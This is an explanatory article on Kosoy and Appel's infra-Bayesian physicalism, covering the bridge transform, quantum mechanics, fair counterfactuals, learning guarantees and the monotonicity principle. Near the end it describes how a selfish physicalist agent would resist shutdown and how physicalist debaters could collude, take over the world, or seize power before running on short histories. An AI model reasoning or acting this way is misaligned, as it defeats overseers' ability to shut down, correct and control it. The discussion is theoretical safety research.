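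These hypotheses have some reasonable properties. For example, if a second program returns either 0 or 1, and the first runs exactly when the second returns 0, then the second must be realized too. A computer that starts a long simulation only if some number is prime has to compute whether the number is prime. But properties like this don't single out one definition of the transform. The 2025 work suggests looking for a list of requirements that only one transform satisfies, which would help decide between the two versions or lead to a better one.

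### Infinite sets

The 2021 theory covers only finite sets of programs, outputs and physical states. On finite sets, a small change in a hypothesis makes only a small change in its bridge transform, but on infinite sets it can make a large one. Suppose the physical state is the position of a pointer on a line. The pointer is at 0 if a program returns 0, and at $1/n$ if it returns 1. For every $n$, the output can be read from the position, and the program is realized. In the limit, the pointer is at 0 in both cases, and the program need not be realized. Kosoy and Appel expect a weaker form of continuity to hold despite such jumps.

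Infinitely many programs raise a different problem. Kosoy wrote in January 2023 that difficulties arose from tracking only which computational universes are close to one another, which had seemed enough. She proposed a structure called a profinite field space, which also keeps track of the separate outputs. A function between two such spaces qualifies only if each new output depends on finitely many original outputs and each original output affects finitely many new ones. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, a related attempt to build a formal logic from infra-Bayesian beliefs, also ran into failures of continuity. It tried several mathematical settings, and none worked.

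### Quantum mechanics

Kosoy and Appel originally assumed a set of physical states with probabilities over them, as in classical physics. Quantum mechanics doesn't provide this. The Born rule gives the probability of each result of any single measurement, but the theory gives no joint probabilities for the results of incompatible measurements.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats the missing correlations as Knightian uncertainty. In its model, a physical state lists the result of every possible measurement on the whole universe at every time. For each policy the agent might follow, the hypothesis contains all the joint distributions that agree with the Born rule on each measurement taken separately. The computational universes are the agent's possible policies, and the bridge transform shows which versions of the agent exist, each having seen a different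 sequence of results.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism gives different numbers from the Copenhagen interpretation, in which each observation collapses the quantum state to fit the result, so only one sequence of results ever happens. Suppose an agent measures a quantum bit that is equally likely to give 0 or 1, and then performs action $a$ or action $b$. Its policy is always to perform $a$. On the Copenhagen view, the probability that nobody sees 0 is one half.

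In the physicalist model, a version of the agent that sees 0 and performs $a$ can be missing only if $\alpha$ contains one of the two policies that perform $b$ after seeing 0. The post constructs a measurement on the agent and the bit together that gives "yes" with probability 2/3 under the actual policy and never under either of those two. By the swapping test, the version can therefore be missing only when the measurement gives "no", which has probability 1/3. The probability that this version doesn't exist is thus at most 1/3, not one half.

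Another measurement, which is certain to give "yes" under the actual policy, shows that there can be more than one version. The probability of "yes" is $\tfrac14$ under each of the two policies that differ from the actual one after one result, and 0 under the policy that differs after both. A version can be missing only if $\alpha$ contains one of these three policies, which has probability at most $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + 0 = \tfrac12$. So with probability at least $\tfrac12$, the universe contains both a version that sees 0 and a version that sees 1. For this reason the post describes the theory as a form of the many-worlds interpretation, in which every result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe.

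The post limits the disagreement with Copenhagen by proving that the greatest probability that a version is missing lies between two functions of its Copenhagen probability. This maximum is close to 1 for results that the Born rule makes very unlikely and close to 0 for very likely ones. The post phrases everything in terms of missing versions because downward closure makes the greatest probability that a version exists equal to 1 in every case.

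The two approaches also have the same best policies in the long run, even when their best average losses differ. A policy that is best on the Copenhagen view has an average loss per step that approaches the physicalist optimum, and vice versa. If the agent can always get from any situation to any other, the best average loss is also the same on both views in the long run. It can differ if the first observation irreversibly traps the agent in a good or bad situation, because the physicalist calculation tends to give more weight to the branch with the lower loss.

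In a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend inside a sealed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend believes that her observation collapsed the state, she will predict different probabilities for Wigner's result from those that follow without a collapse. The post gives her a loss that depends only on what Wigner sees. A physicalist friend then chooses the policy that is best if no collapse occurs, while a friend who believes in collapse chooses a different one.

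The developers of infra-Bayesian physicalism, who now call it Formal Computation Realism, regard quantum mechanics as a test that the theory has passed, at least to a first approximation. The test was partial because the model assumes the Born rule rather than deriving it. The model also divides the universe into an agent and an environment and writes the agent's policy directly into the equations of motion, which reintroduces the boundary that the theory was meant to remove. The post describes this as a simplification. In a realistic version, $\Gamma$ would include programs that calculate the predictions of quantum field theory digit by digit, and the agent's policy would be connected to the physical state only through an account of how the agent came to exist.

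## Locating the agent's program and evaluating its policies

The bridge transform determines which programs a hypothetical universe runs. The agent looks for its own source code among these programs. Kosoy and Appel call this source code $G$. It takes a history as input and returns an action, so $G(h)$ is a separate computation for each history $h$, and the set $R$ includes all of these computations. The agent exists with the memories $h$ in a universe if that universe runs $G$ on $h$.

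Kosoy explained the search to Filan with the example of a red room. The agent tests whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see one by supposing first that $G$ responds to a red room by lifting its left hand, and then that it lifts its right hand instead. The hypothesis predicts a red room if and only if the physical world differs between the two cases, because a difference means that something in the world is running $G$ on that input.

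The agent needs to know its own code. Programmers can arrange this with quining, a technique that gives a program a copy of its own text. The agent can have this text without knowing what $G$ returns on every history, so it can still be uncertain about its own behaviour. People don't know their own source code, and may not have any. Kosoy thinks this matters little, because a person can follow the theory's advice by working through a procedure that has access to its own text, and an outside observer who knows an agent's code can assess the agent even if the agent doesn't know that code.

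### Counting copies

A universe can contain no copies of the agent, one copy or several. If it runs $G$ on a red room and on a green room, it contains two copies with different experiences. But if eighty computers run $G$ on the same history $h$, they do not count as eighty copies in the theory. The set $\alpha$ shows only whether its members agree about $G(h)$, and this is the same whether one computer runs $G$ on $h$ or eighty do.

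Kosoy argues that the number of copies of a program shouldn't matter, because there is no principled point at which two copies become one. Two servers running the same program in different rooms look like two copies, and perhaps they still do in the same room. But a single computer might compute every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or it might just have thicker wires. Her view takes a side in anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. Some people hold that I am ten times as likely to be in a universe with ten exact copies of me as in a universe with one, whereas a physicalist agent gives the two universes the same weight.

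### Naive and fair counterfactuals

To choose between policies, the agent has to work out what would happen if it followed each of them. For a policy $\pi$, Kosoy and Appel pick out the pairs $(y, \alpha)$ that are consistent with following it. As before, $y$ is a computational universe and $\alpha$ is the set of universes that physics cannot tell apart from it. Write $G^y(h)$ for the action that $G$ takes on history $h$ according to $y$. The naive definition requires $G$ to agree with $\pi$ everywhere:

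$$C^\pi_{\text{naive}} = \{(y, \alpha) \in \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma : G^y(h) = \pi(h) \text{ for every history } h\}$$

The fair definition requires agreement only on a smaller set of histories, $H^{y\alpha}$:

$$C^\pi_{\text{fair}} = \{(y, \alpha) \in \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma : G^y(h) = \pi(h) \text{ for every } h \in H^{y\alpha}\}$$

A history belongs to $H^{y\alpha}$ if it meets two conditions. First, the universe must have computed all the earlier steps. This means that $G(g) = a$ must hold in every member of $\alpha$ for each action $a$ in the history, where $g$ is the part of the history before $a$. This excludes memories of moments when nothing ran the agent and of actions it would not have taken. The second condition concerns a computer that the agent can use for experiments. If the history includes the computer reporting that some program returned 1, that program must return 1 in $y$.

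The two definitions can recommend different actions. Suppose an agent pulls a lever twice, sees a coloured light each time, and then chooses the left or right door. It considers two hypotheses equally likely. In universe A, the light is always red and the left door is correct. In universe B, the light is always green and the right door is correct. Choosing the wrong door gives a loss of 1. Universe B also contains a prankster, who runs a copy of $G$ with an implanted memory of two pulls and two red lights. If that copy picks the left door, the prankster causes a loss of 10.

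Suppose the agent has seen red twice. Under the naive definition, its policy also determines what the prankster's copy does. Choosing left gives a loss of 0 in A and 10 in B, for an average of 5. Choosing right gives a loss of 1 in A and 0 in B, for an average of 0.5, so the agent goes right, even though its evidence suggests that door is wrong. Under the fair definition, the policy does not determine what the prankster's copy does, because universe B never ran $G$ on the history with one pull and one red light. The agent treats that copy as part of the outside world and assumes the worst about it, so the loss in B is 10 under either policy. The averages are then 5 for left and 5.5 for right, and the agent goes left.

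By the naive calculation, the fair agent chooses badly, because the prankster's copy runs the same program and so will also go left, and the damage will follow. Supporters of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy in advance for every situation its program might face, could reasonably argue that the agent ought to take this into account. Kosoy and Appel reject the naive definition because it makes learning impossible to guarantee. An agent has to trust its memory in order to learn, and it also has to trust its computer if it is to learn from computations. If it must answer for every copy with a false memory, its memories never determine what it should do, since there is always some hypothesis in which acting on them is penalized.

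The fair definition requires logical continuity, not physical continuity. An agent that sleeps or has a general anaesthetic still meets the requirement, as long as its sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped. A more patient prankster could also meet it by running $G$ from the beginning and showing it a red light after each pull. Every step would then be real, so that copy would count in evaluating the policy too, and the agent would be right to wonder which of the two situations it was in.

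Kosoy and Appel call the fair definition tentative because they had only one result in its favour. The result is that whether a pair $(y, \alpha)$ is consistent with a policy depends only on what the policy does in situations it could reach, not on what it would do after actions it never takes. This is a reasonable requirement, but other definitions might satisfy it too. They hoped to justify their choice by proving that agents who use it learn well. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the whole framework "still somewhat tentative".

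### The loss of a policy

Let $\Lambda$ be the agent's overall belief about computations, the mixture of its transformed hypotheses. Let $L(y, \alpha)$ be a loss that depends on what programs output and on which facts about them are manifest. The loss of a policy is

$$L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi, \zeta) = \big(\Lambda \cap \top_{C^\pi_{\text{fair}}}\big)(L) = \max_{\substack{\theta \in \Lambda \\ \mathrm{supp}\,\theta \subseteq C^\pi_{\text{fair}}}} \; \sum_{(y, \alpha)} \theta(y, \alpha)\, L(y, \alpha).$$

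Here $\zeta$ is the prior over hypotheses, and $\top_C$ is the set of all contributions that put weight only on members of $C$. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the agent keeps the contributions in its belief that are consistent with following $\pi$ and takes the worst expected loss among them. It then adopts the policy with the smallest worst-case loss.

The agent chooses its whole policy in advance and never updates its prior, but evidence still matters because the agent's response to a history $h$ depends on the hypotheses under which $h$ happens. If nothing ever runs $G$ on $h$ under some hypothesis, then changing $\pi(h)$ makes no difference under that hypothesis, at least to an agent that cares only about which computations physics runs. The agent can therefore ignore that hypothesis when it chooses its response to $h$.

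The formula does not rescale what is left after it discards the inconsistent contributions. The agent therefore needs Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour, as the problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills shows. Let the loss be 11 minus the money received, so taking the ten gives a loss of 1 and taking the five gives a loss of 6. Suppose the agent instead has an ordinary probability distribution over its own choice, with a 90 per cent chance of taking the ten. Keeping only the cases in which it takes the ten gives $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, while keeping only those in which it takes the five gives $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$. The five looks better only because the agent thinks it is unlikely to take it. If the agent were certain of taking the ten, nothing would remain in the other case and the five would have a loss of zero, an outcome that Kosoy calls "Nirvana".

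With Knightian uncertainty, the belief contains one complete distribution in which the agent takes the ten and another in which it takes the five. Taking the ten has a loss of 1 and taking the five has a loss of 6, so the agent takes the ten. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent can therefore evaluate an action it doesn't take without dividing by the probability of taking it. This requires the agent's hypotheses to leave its own choices open.

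### Physicalist intelligence

So far the code $G$ has been fixed while the policy varied. In reality the code determines the policy, and Kosoy and Appel also want to assess the code. Let $G^*$ be the policy that $G$ actually carries out, and let $\xi$ be a baseline distribution over policies. The physicalist intelligence of $G$ is

$$g(G \mid \xi; \zeta, L) = -\log \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi, \zeta) \leq L_{\mathrm{pol}}(G^*, \zeta)\big].$$

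The agent's score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from the baseline does at least as well as the agent. With logarithms to base 2, the agent scores 10 if one random policy in 1,024 does this well, and about 20 if one in a million does. Kosoy and Appel suggest simplicity priors for both $\zeta$ and $\xi$. The calculation of $L_{\mathrm{pol}}$ also uses the agent's code, because the fair counterfactual refers to it, as does the loss function of an agent that cares about its own experiences.

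There is no obvious way to define a physicalist counterpart of AIXI with infinite intelligence. A simplicity prior gives the policy of an $\ell$-bit program a weight of at least roughly $2^{-\ell}$. The probability in the formula includes this weight, because the agent's own policy always does as well as itself, so the score cannot be much more than $\ell$. An agent with infinite intelligence would therefore need infinitely long code, but $g$ isn't defined for agents that no program can implement.

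Kosoy and Appel considered extending the definition to agents that are not single finite programs, but this leads to a problem of self-reference. The ideal agent must follow the policy with the least loss, but the loss depends on where in the universe that agent is running. Changing the code to improve the policy changes what the agent is looking for, and it isn't clear that this process ever settles. They still expect an infinite version of the theory to allow agents with arbitrarily high finite scores. Such an agent would obtain its own code by quining, then search by brute force for a policy within some small distance of the best. In 2021 they listed the proof as future work.

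### Recovering the ordinary theory

A theory that doesn't assume a boundary between agent and environment should still give the usual answers when there is one. Kosoy and Appel test this by translating ordinary hypotheses into physicalist ones. They start with a causal law $W$, which assigns to each policy a set of distributions over complete sequences of actions and observations. "Causal" means that the environment responds only to what the agent does, not to what it would have done in other situations.

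In the translation, the only programs are the computations $G(h)$, so a computational universe is the same thing as a policy. The physical state is the complete sequence of actions and observations. The hypothesis $\Theta_W$ represents total uncertainty about the policy and uses $W$ to connect each policy to what happens.

For example, suppose an agent presses a button or waits, sees a red or green light, and then goes left or right. It can face five histories, one before its first action and four after it, with two actions available in each, so there are $2^5 = 32$ policies. If it presses, sees red and goes left, eight of the 32 policies would have produced this sequence. All eight press at the start and go left after pressing and seeing red, and together they cover every combination of actions in the other three histories. Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform yields exactly this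 set of eight as the largest possible $\alpha$. The physical state therefore fixes $G$ only on the two histories that happened.

Corollary 4.3 then states that the physicalist loss equals the ordinary one:

$$\big(\mathrm{pr}_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_W) \cap \top_{C^\pi_{\text{fair}}}\big)(L_{\text{phys}}) = W(\pi; L)$$

The right side is the worst expected loss of $\pi$ under the law $W$. The left side is the physicalist calculation, in which $L_{\text{phys}}$ is the ordinary loss $L$ translated for an agent that cares only about its own history. The naive counterfactual would also pass this test, because no copy has false memories in such a world, so the corollary doesn't help decide between the definitions.

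Corollary 4.5 extends the result to an agent with a computer that runs other programs. It further assumes that those programs are not entangled with the agent. In particular, the agent's beliefs about their outputs must not depend on its policy. Kosoy and Appel show that the bridge transform then lies between two extremes, one in which all the other programs are realized and one in which none need be, but they do not compute it exactly. An agent that cares only about its own history has the same loss at both extremes, so the exact transform isn't needed to find that loss.

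These assumptions exclude many of the cases where one might want a physicalist theory. The agent can't use its computer to simulate itself in any situation it hasn't actually been through. If it could, a physicalist agent would expect to experience the simulations, while an ordinary agent would regard them as output on a screen.

Agreement also fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would have done elsewhere. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, pays the agent only if the agent would have handed over money after tails. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent gets paid. The payment depends on what $G$ returns after tails, so the physical state fixes that output and $G$ is realized on a history that ends in tails. This holds whether the predictor ran a detailed simulation or reached its forecast in some other way. The ordinary calculation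 counts only the agent's loss after heads. A selfish physicalist agent can also incur the loss of a second copy, which saw tails and paid.

Kosoy and Appel call this an artefact and expect that agents with other values can avoid it, for instance by counting only copies outside a predictor's simulation. Such agents would need a way to tell which copies those are, although the theory otherwise treats a computation as equally real wherever it runs.

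### Answering the objections to the boundary

Kosoy and Appel raised four objections to agents with a fixed boundary, about bridge rules, the towel over the camera, the agent's origins and hostile simulators. Their physicalist answers are informal arguments that no theorem yet supports.

A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rule, so it doesn't need the extra bits to describe one. The agent starts out knowing that it is an instance of $G$, and doesn't need data to rule out being a clump of dust. Kosoy and Appel conclude that it should learn faster. But a hypothesis still has to specify how the outputs of programs relate to the state of the world. When Filan asked how much work this takes, Kosoy replied that the prior should include all sorts of connections, and that evidence would narrow them down. Whether the right connection has a short description depends on the prior, and in 2021 she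 and Appel had not yet defined a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses.

The towel should cause less trouble for a similar reason. In a physicalist hypothesis, the condition "all pixels are black" is no longer short, because it has to pick out the agent's camera or inputs from everything else in the universe. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this adds about the length of the agent's source code to the description. If the code is a million bits long, the rival hypothesis's prior probability falls by a factor of around $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, compared with about a thousand for a Cartesian agent, for which the condition adds only ten bits. This protection disappears if the prior measures description length relative to the agent's own code, since referring to $G$ then takes almost no extra bits.

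Physicalist agents can also reason about why they exist. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, but the agent comes to exist with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.001 under the second. Suppose also that the agent's choice affects its loss only if it exists, and by the same amount under both hypotheses. The first hypothesis then has 900 times as much influence on the policy, so the agent behaves as if its existence were evidence for that hypothesis.

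This does not generally reward hypotheses for filling the universe with copies of $G$. At the extreme, if a universe ran $G$ on every possible history, every experience would occur whatever the agent did. The agent's choice would then hardly affect the loss, so such a hypothesis would also have little influence. Kosoy and Appel note that there are exceptions, such as an agent that cares about its actions but not about what it observes, though they consider them contrived.

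Infra-Bayesian physicalism offers a more modest answer to the problem of hostile simulators. A physicalist AI can still consider it credible that beings in another universe are simulating it. But the ordinary hypothesis no longer needs a long bridge rule, so the simulation hypothesis should not be favored by a factor like $2^{100}$. If both hypotheses remain credible, a cautious algorithm can refuse to take drastic steps unless both hypotheses support them. The same algorithm would not help a Cartesian agent that had already dismissed the true hypothesis.

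Kosoy told Filan that she hoped to go further, with a version of the game theorist Robert Aumann's theorem that people who start with the same prior and know each other's opinions cannot agree to disagree. Cartesian agents each define their prior from their own point of view, so an AI system can become convinced that it is in a simulation while its user, who sees the same evidence from another position, has no reason to think so. She conjectured that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree. An agreement theorem would rule out the failure in which the AI system alone is deceived, although the agents could still all be wrong.

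### Is Solomonoff's prior enough?

According to one general argument, none of this should be necessary. For a selfish agent, one can rewrite physicalism as an ordinary theory with a boundary and a peculiar prior over observations. AIXI relies on Solomonoff's prior, which is universal, meaning it gives every computable prior at least some fixed share of its weight. It would therefore include the physicalist prior, and AIXI would learn to predict as well as a physicalist.

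Kosoy and Appel answer that the size of the share matters. A description of the physicalist prior has to include the agent's source code, $G$, because the prior gives the probabilities of what $G$ will observe. If $G$ is $\ell$ bits long, the share is around $2^{-\ell}$. Intelligent agents need long code by this kind of measure, as the limit on $g$ shows, so the more intelligent the agent, the less weight it initially gives to physicalism. AIXI has no finite code, so its share is zero.

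This is a good answer for AIXI, but it reopens an earlier dispute for agents with finite code. For them, a share of $2^{-\ell}$ adds only a bounded number of mistakes, as a long bridge rule does, so Kosoy and Appel have to rely on their earlier replies about practical algorithms and irreversible errors. They also point out that the argument works in reverse. Translating a Cartesian hypothesis into a physicalist one requires the source code too, so an intelligent physicalist would be slow to accept that it had a special place in the universe, even if it did.

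The question is open for agents with limited computing power. Their code might be short, which would remove the penalty, but Kosoy and Appel suspect that a similar penalty could arise from the size of the physical state space that the translation needs. Kosoy thinks the theory would be useful even if Cartesian agents discovered physicalism by themselves, because it would describe what those agents came to believe.

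### Guarantees about learning

Most of the case for physicalism rests on the claim that its agents would learn better. Learning theorists usually express such claims as regret bounds. Regret is the difference between the agent's loss and the loss of the best policy for the agent's actual environment. A set of environments is learnable if some family of policies brings regret towards zero in all of them.

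Some sets of environments are not learnable by any agent. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two environments. In one, a certain first move leads to permanent heaven, where the loss on every later turn is the least possible, and any other first move leads to permanent hell. In the other, the results are reversed. Suppose the loss per turn is 0 in heaven and 1 in hell, and an agent makes that move with probability $p$. Its long-run regret per turn is $1 - p$ in one environment and $p$ in the other, so it is 1/2 or more in at least one of them. Such an irreversible choice is called a trap, and neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps.

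Kosoy and Appel did not prove any regret bounds in 2021. The next year, Kosoy described to Filan the simplest ones she expected to be provable. If an experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in, and the agent loses almost nothing by performing it, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Likewise, if the agent loses nothing by running a program on its computer, it should do as well as if it had already known the output. Such results would give the fair counterfactual the support it lacks, but they assume there are no traps, and traps are the hard part of the problem.

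In later notes, Kosoy proposed a different goal. Because of traps, she wrote, an agent cannot in general learn which physical universe it inhabits. But it can learn about mathematics, since running a program to see what it returns is usually harmless. Her proposed agent has three parts: a simulator, a learner and a controller. The simulator runs programs on request. The learner decides which programs to run during a training period with no contact with the outside world, then writes a program for the controller, which acts in the world. The learner meets her condition if the gap between its loss and the best achievable loss shrinks to zero as training continues.

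The condition ignores the side effects of the simulator's own computations, such as the physical consequences of running them, because unlimited experimentation would otherwise be unsafe. The condition must also handle a problem specific to physicalism. Efficient learners often sample at random and accept a small chance of a misleading sample. If a universe contains enough copies of the agent, some of them will almost certainly draw such a sample, so the small chance can no longer be ignored. Kosoy therefore gives the learner credit if its behaviour is close to that of a learner with a low loss.

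This is a considerable change from the original hope. An agent that met the condition would come close to making the best plan given its prior over physical universes, but nothing would guarantee that the prior was any good. Kosoy and Appel claimed in 2021 that physicalist agents would need less data to find the true laws of nature and their own place among them. The notes define the new kind of learning but don't show that any algorithm achieves it.

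About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy reported that she had made little progress on its open problems and had mostly worked on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits. Bandit problems are simple repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, and they don't require physicalism. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a regret bound for a physicalist agent.

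## What a physicalist agent can value

The loss $L(y, \alpha)$ that a physicalist agent minimizes refers only to programs, not to physical states. This is an odd way to express a goal, since most goals concern physical things such as paperclips, gardens or other people. Kosoy and Appel chose it because of a problem called an ontological crisis, which arises when an agent's values are stated in terms that don't appear in its best theory of the world.

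### Values stated in the wrong terms

Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and then finds that quantum field theory predicts the world better than any theory of solid objects. The new theory contains fields but no paperclips. Every physicalist hypothesis comes with its own set of physical states $\Phi$, so a loss defined on the states of one hypothesis is meaningless under another.

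Kosoy and Appel reject the obvious repair, which is to fix one vocabulary for values, $\Phi_0$, and require each hypothesis to include a function from $\Phi$ to $\Phi_0$. In their view, this function is a bridge rule and brings back the same problems. Hostile simulators could write a picture of our paperclips into the simplest physical quantities of their own universe, which would make the translation very short. There is also a counterpart to the towel over the camera, because a hypothesis that can refer to paperclips needs few extra bits to add that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red.

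A physicalist agent attaches value to realized computations. The bridge transform turns every hypothesis, whatever its physics, into a belief about the same pairs $(y, \alpha)$, so the agent can switch from a theory of atoms to a theory of fields without restating its goal. The pairs also don't depend on the agent's actions and observations. A Cartesian agent's rewards are defined over its own inputs and outputs, so it's hard to say what it would mean for a person and a robot to want the same thing. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that two physicalist agents want the same thing if they have the same loss function. But the agent's designers have to express every goal as a claim about programs.

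### The loss of a selfish agent

A selfish agent cares only about its own history, so the relevant program is its source code $G$. Start with an ordinary loss $L(d)$ for each complete history $d$. Let $X^{y\alpha}$ be the set of histories that the agent actually lives through, each ending with an action. For a history to be in this set, the universe must run $G$ at every step, including the last. The physicalist loss is then

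$$L_{\text{phys}}(y, \alpha) = \min_{ha \in X^{y\alpha}} \; \max_{d \,:\, ha \sqsubseteq d} L(d),$$

where $ha \sqsubseteq d$ means that $d$ begins with the history $h$ followed by the action $a$. The maximum deals with histories that stop early, by giving each one the loss of its worst possible continuation. The minimum then picks the experienced history that comes out best.

Take the agent that presses a button or waits, sees a red or green light, and goes left or right. Suppose its policy is to press and then always go left. After pressing, the loss is 2 for red and left, 4 for green and left, 6 for red and right, and 9 for green and right.

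| What the universe runs | Worst continuation of each experienced history | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ at both steps, with a red light | press: 9; press, red, left: 2 | 2 |
| $G$ at the first step only | press: 9 | 9 |
| $G$ at both steps, once with each light | press: 9; press, red, left: 2; press, green, left: 4 | 2 |

In the first row, one copy lives to the end, and its loss is the ordinary one. In the second row, the agent dies after pressing the button. Its loss is 9, the loss for going right after a green light, which this agent would never have done. Death is therefore worse than either life it could have led after pressing. In the third row, there are two copies, and only the better-off one counts.

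Kosoy and Appel call this definition somewhat arbitrary. A selfish agent could instead add up a benefit for each experience it has, and Kosoy later explained that she and Appel used the minimum because it seemed less extreme than a sum.

### Gliders and diamonds

If an agent cares about things it cannot see, its loss must refer to programs other than $G$. Kosoy and Appel's first construction adds a program that computes the next state of a hidden part of the world from its current state, the agent's action and a choice left to nature. A history then counts only if the universe runs this program at every step, in addition to running $G$, and the agent's observations match the hidden states.

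The next example defines value without referring to the agent. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. Suppose an agent wants as many gliders as possible. The relevant programs compute the state of one cell $t$ steps later from the block of cells that could affect it. This block is 3 by 3 cells for one step and 21 by 21 for ten.

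The agent considers finite pieces of the game's history. A piece $(C, h)$ consists of a set $C$ of cells at particular times and a function $h$ that gives their states. It counts as real if it meets two conditions. It must include everything in the past that could have affected its cells, and every computational universe in $\alpha$ must agree that the rule leads from its earlier states to its later ones. The loss has the same form as before:

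$$L_{\text{c-phys}}(y, \alpha) = \min_{(C, h)\ \text{real}} \; \max_{g \,:\, g|_C = h} L(g)$$

Each real piece gets the loss of the worst complete history $g$ that contains it, and the result is the lowest of these losses. A hypothesis can describe a universe of atoms rather than a Game of Life, and gliders exist under that hypothesis if the atoms carry out the game's computations, for instance because they make up a laptop running the game.

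Diamonds work similarly, except that someone must first choose a theory of physics in which to define them. One definition might use the chemical properties of diamond and another its molecular structure in quantum mechanics. These definitions could agree in our universe and differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice as a matter of definition. A history containing diamonds is then real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. If the chosen theory leaves some things undetermined, Knightian uncertainty can fill the gaps.

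Theories with chance events are harder to handle, and Kosoy and Appel leave the problem open. The construction checks whether a program, given one state, returns exactly the next state in the history. If a theory gives an atom a 30 per cent chance of decaying, its program returns a probability, so there is no single next state to compare with the history.

On this account, a detailed enough simulation of a diamond is as good as a diamond. A simulated diamond would not serve someone who wanted to cut glass, though the loss could also refer to the glass. Kosoy and Appel think human values are not very different from the diamond case, because most of what people value concerns people and their relationships, and our brains contain an implicit theory of people that could take the place of physics. The idea is more plausible for friendship than for diamonds, since many people would accept that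 a perfectly simulated friend is still a friend, but nobody has written down the theory of people it requires.

### Why running more programs is never worse

None of these loss functions rises when the universe runs more programs. This follows from the one-sidedness of the bridge transform. Whenever it allows a pair $(y, \alpha)$, it also allows $(y, \alpha')$ for any smaller set $\alpha'$ that contains $y$, and a smaller set makes more facts manifest.

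For any loss $f$, define a second loss that looks through all these smaller sets and takes the worst:

$$f^{\max}(y, \alpha) = \max_{\alpha' \subseteq \alpha,\; y \in \alpha'} f(y, \alpha')$$

Proposition 3.1 of Kosoy and Appel implies that $\Lambda(f) = \Lambda(f^{\max})$ for every belief $\Lambda$ that the transform produces. The left side cannot be larger, because $f$ never exceeds $f^{\max}$. It cannot be smaller either, because for any contribution in $\Lambda$, we can move the probability on each $(y, \alpha)$ to the pair $(y, \alpha')$ at which $f$ is greatest. The new contribution is still in $\Lambda$, since the move only makes more facts manifest. The expected value of $f$ under the new contribution equals the expected value of $f^{\max}$ under the old one.

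For example, suppose running a certain program amounts to torturing someone, and the program returns 0 or 1. The agent's designers set the loss at 10 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent runs the program, the loss is 10. If the agent doesn't run it, and nothing else in physics depends on the output, the transform still allows that the program may be running somewhere, so the worst-case loss is again 10. The agent is therefore indifferent between torturing and refraining, even though its designers penalized torture.

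Kosoy and Appel therefore require from the start that the loss never falls when fewer facts are manifest, and they call this the monotonicity principle. Kosoy illustrated it for a reader with an agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe can run the agent's program on neither, on one or on both, and the losses must satisfy

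$$\begin{aligned} L(\alpha_{\text{neither}}) &\geq L(\alpha_{\text{red}}) \geq L(\alpha_{\text{both}}), \\ L(\alpha_{\text{neither}}) &\geq L(\alpha_{\text{green}}) \geq L(\alpha_{\text{both}}). \end{aligned}$$

Suppose the agent likes green rooms and hates red ones. Its loss can be 10 for neither room, 10 for red alone, 2 for green alone and 2 for both. Seeing a red room then doesn't change its loss, and the agent can't treat red rooms as any worse than this. It cannot give red alone a loss of 12, because it would then prefer not existing to seeing red. It also cannot prefer green alone to both.

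For a selfish agent, then, death is the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse, however miserable the copy is. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to it. Adding a separate world that never interacts with this one can't make things worse, whatever happens there.

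The principle also undermines some proposals for making AI systems safe. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, and one's gain is meant to be the other's loss. Kosoy pointed out that physicalist agents cannot be opposed in this way, because if $L$ and $-L$ both satisfy the principle, then $L$ must be constant. Two physicalist debaters would do better to cooperate, take over the world, and run each debater's code on the input "I won the debate". Another proposal is to make an AI system care much more about the near future than the distant future, so that it has little reason to make long-term plans. But a physicalist agent doesn't care when a program runs. If it mostly values running on short histories, it can seize power first and then run itself on those histories.

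### Worse than nothing

Many people believe that some lives are worse than no life, and that a world containing only agony would be worse than an empty one. A physicalist agent cannot have these preferences. When a reader asked Kosoy how the theory could model humans, she said she didn't know, though she and Appel had given four possible replies in 2021, roughly in order of plausibility.

The first reply is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors could survive and reproduce without being so, and it took centuries for people to stop regarding human minds as metaphysically special. To describe us, the theory might need an extra part that predicts which of several copies a person will experience being. This could explain some of our attitudes to our own survival. It explains less well why people think the suffering of strangers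 can be worse than nothing, since they can think this without believing that minds are special or wondering which copy they will be. And even if the reply correctly explains why human preferences violate the principle, an AI system built to serve those preferences still couldn't represent them.

The second reply is that something is wrong with the formalism. The conservative bridge transform is an attempt to fix it.

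According to the third, nobody can be certain what death is like, because every death is the agent's first. Suppose that oblivion and torture both have a loss of 10, and that the agent gives a 20 per cent chance to a pleasant afterlife with a loss of 0. Death then has an expected loss of 8, so the agent prefers it to torture. This reproduces the human preference, but for a reason few people would recognise as their own. The preference should weaken as a person becomes more convinced that death is the end, and vanish for someone who is certain of it. Yet people who firmly expect oblivion also say they would choose death over endless torture, often because they expect oblivion.

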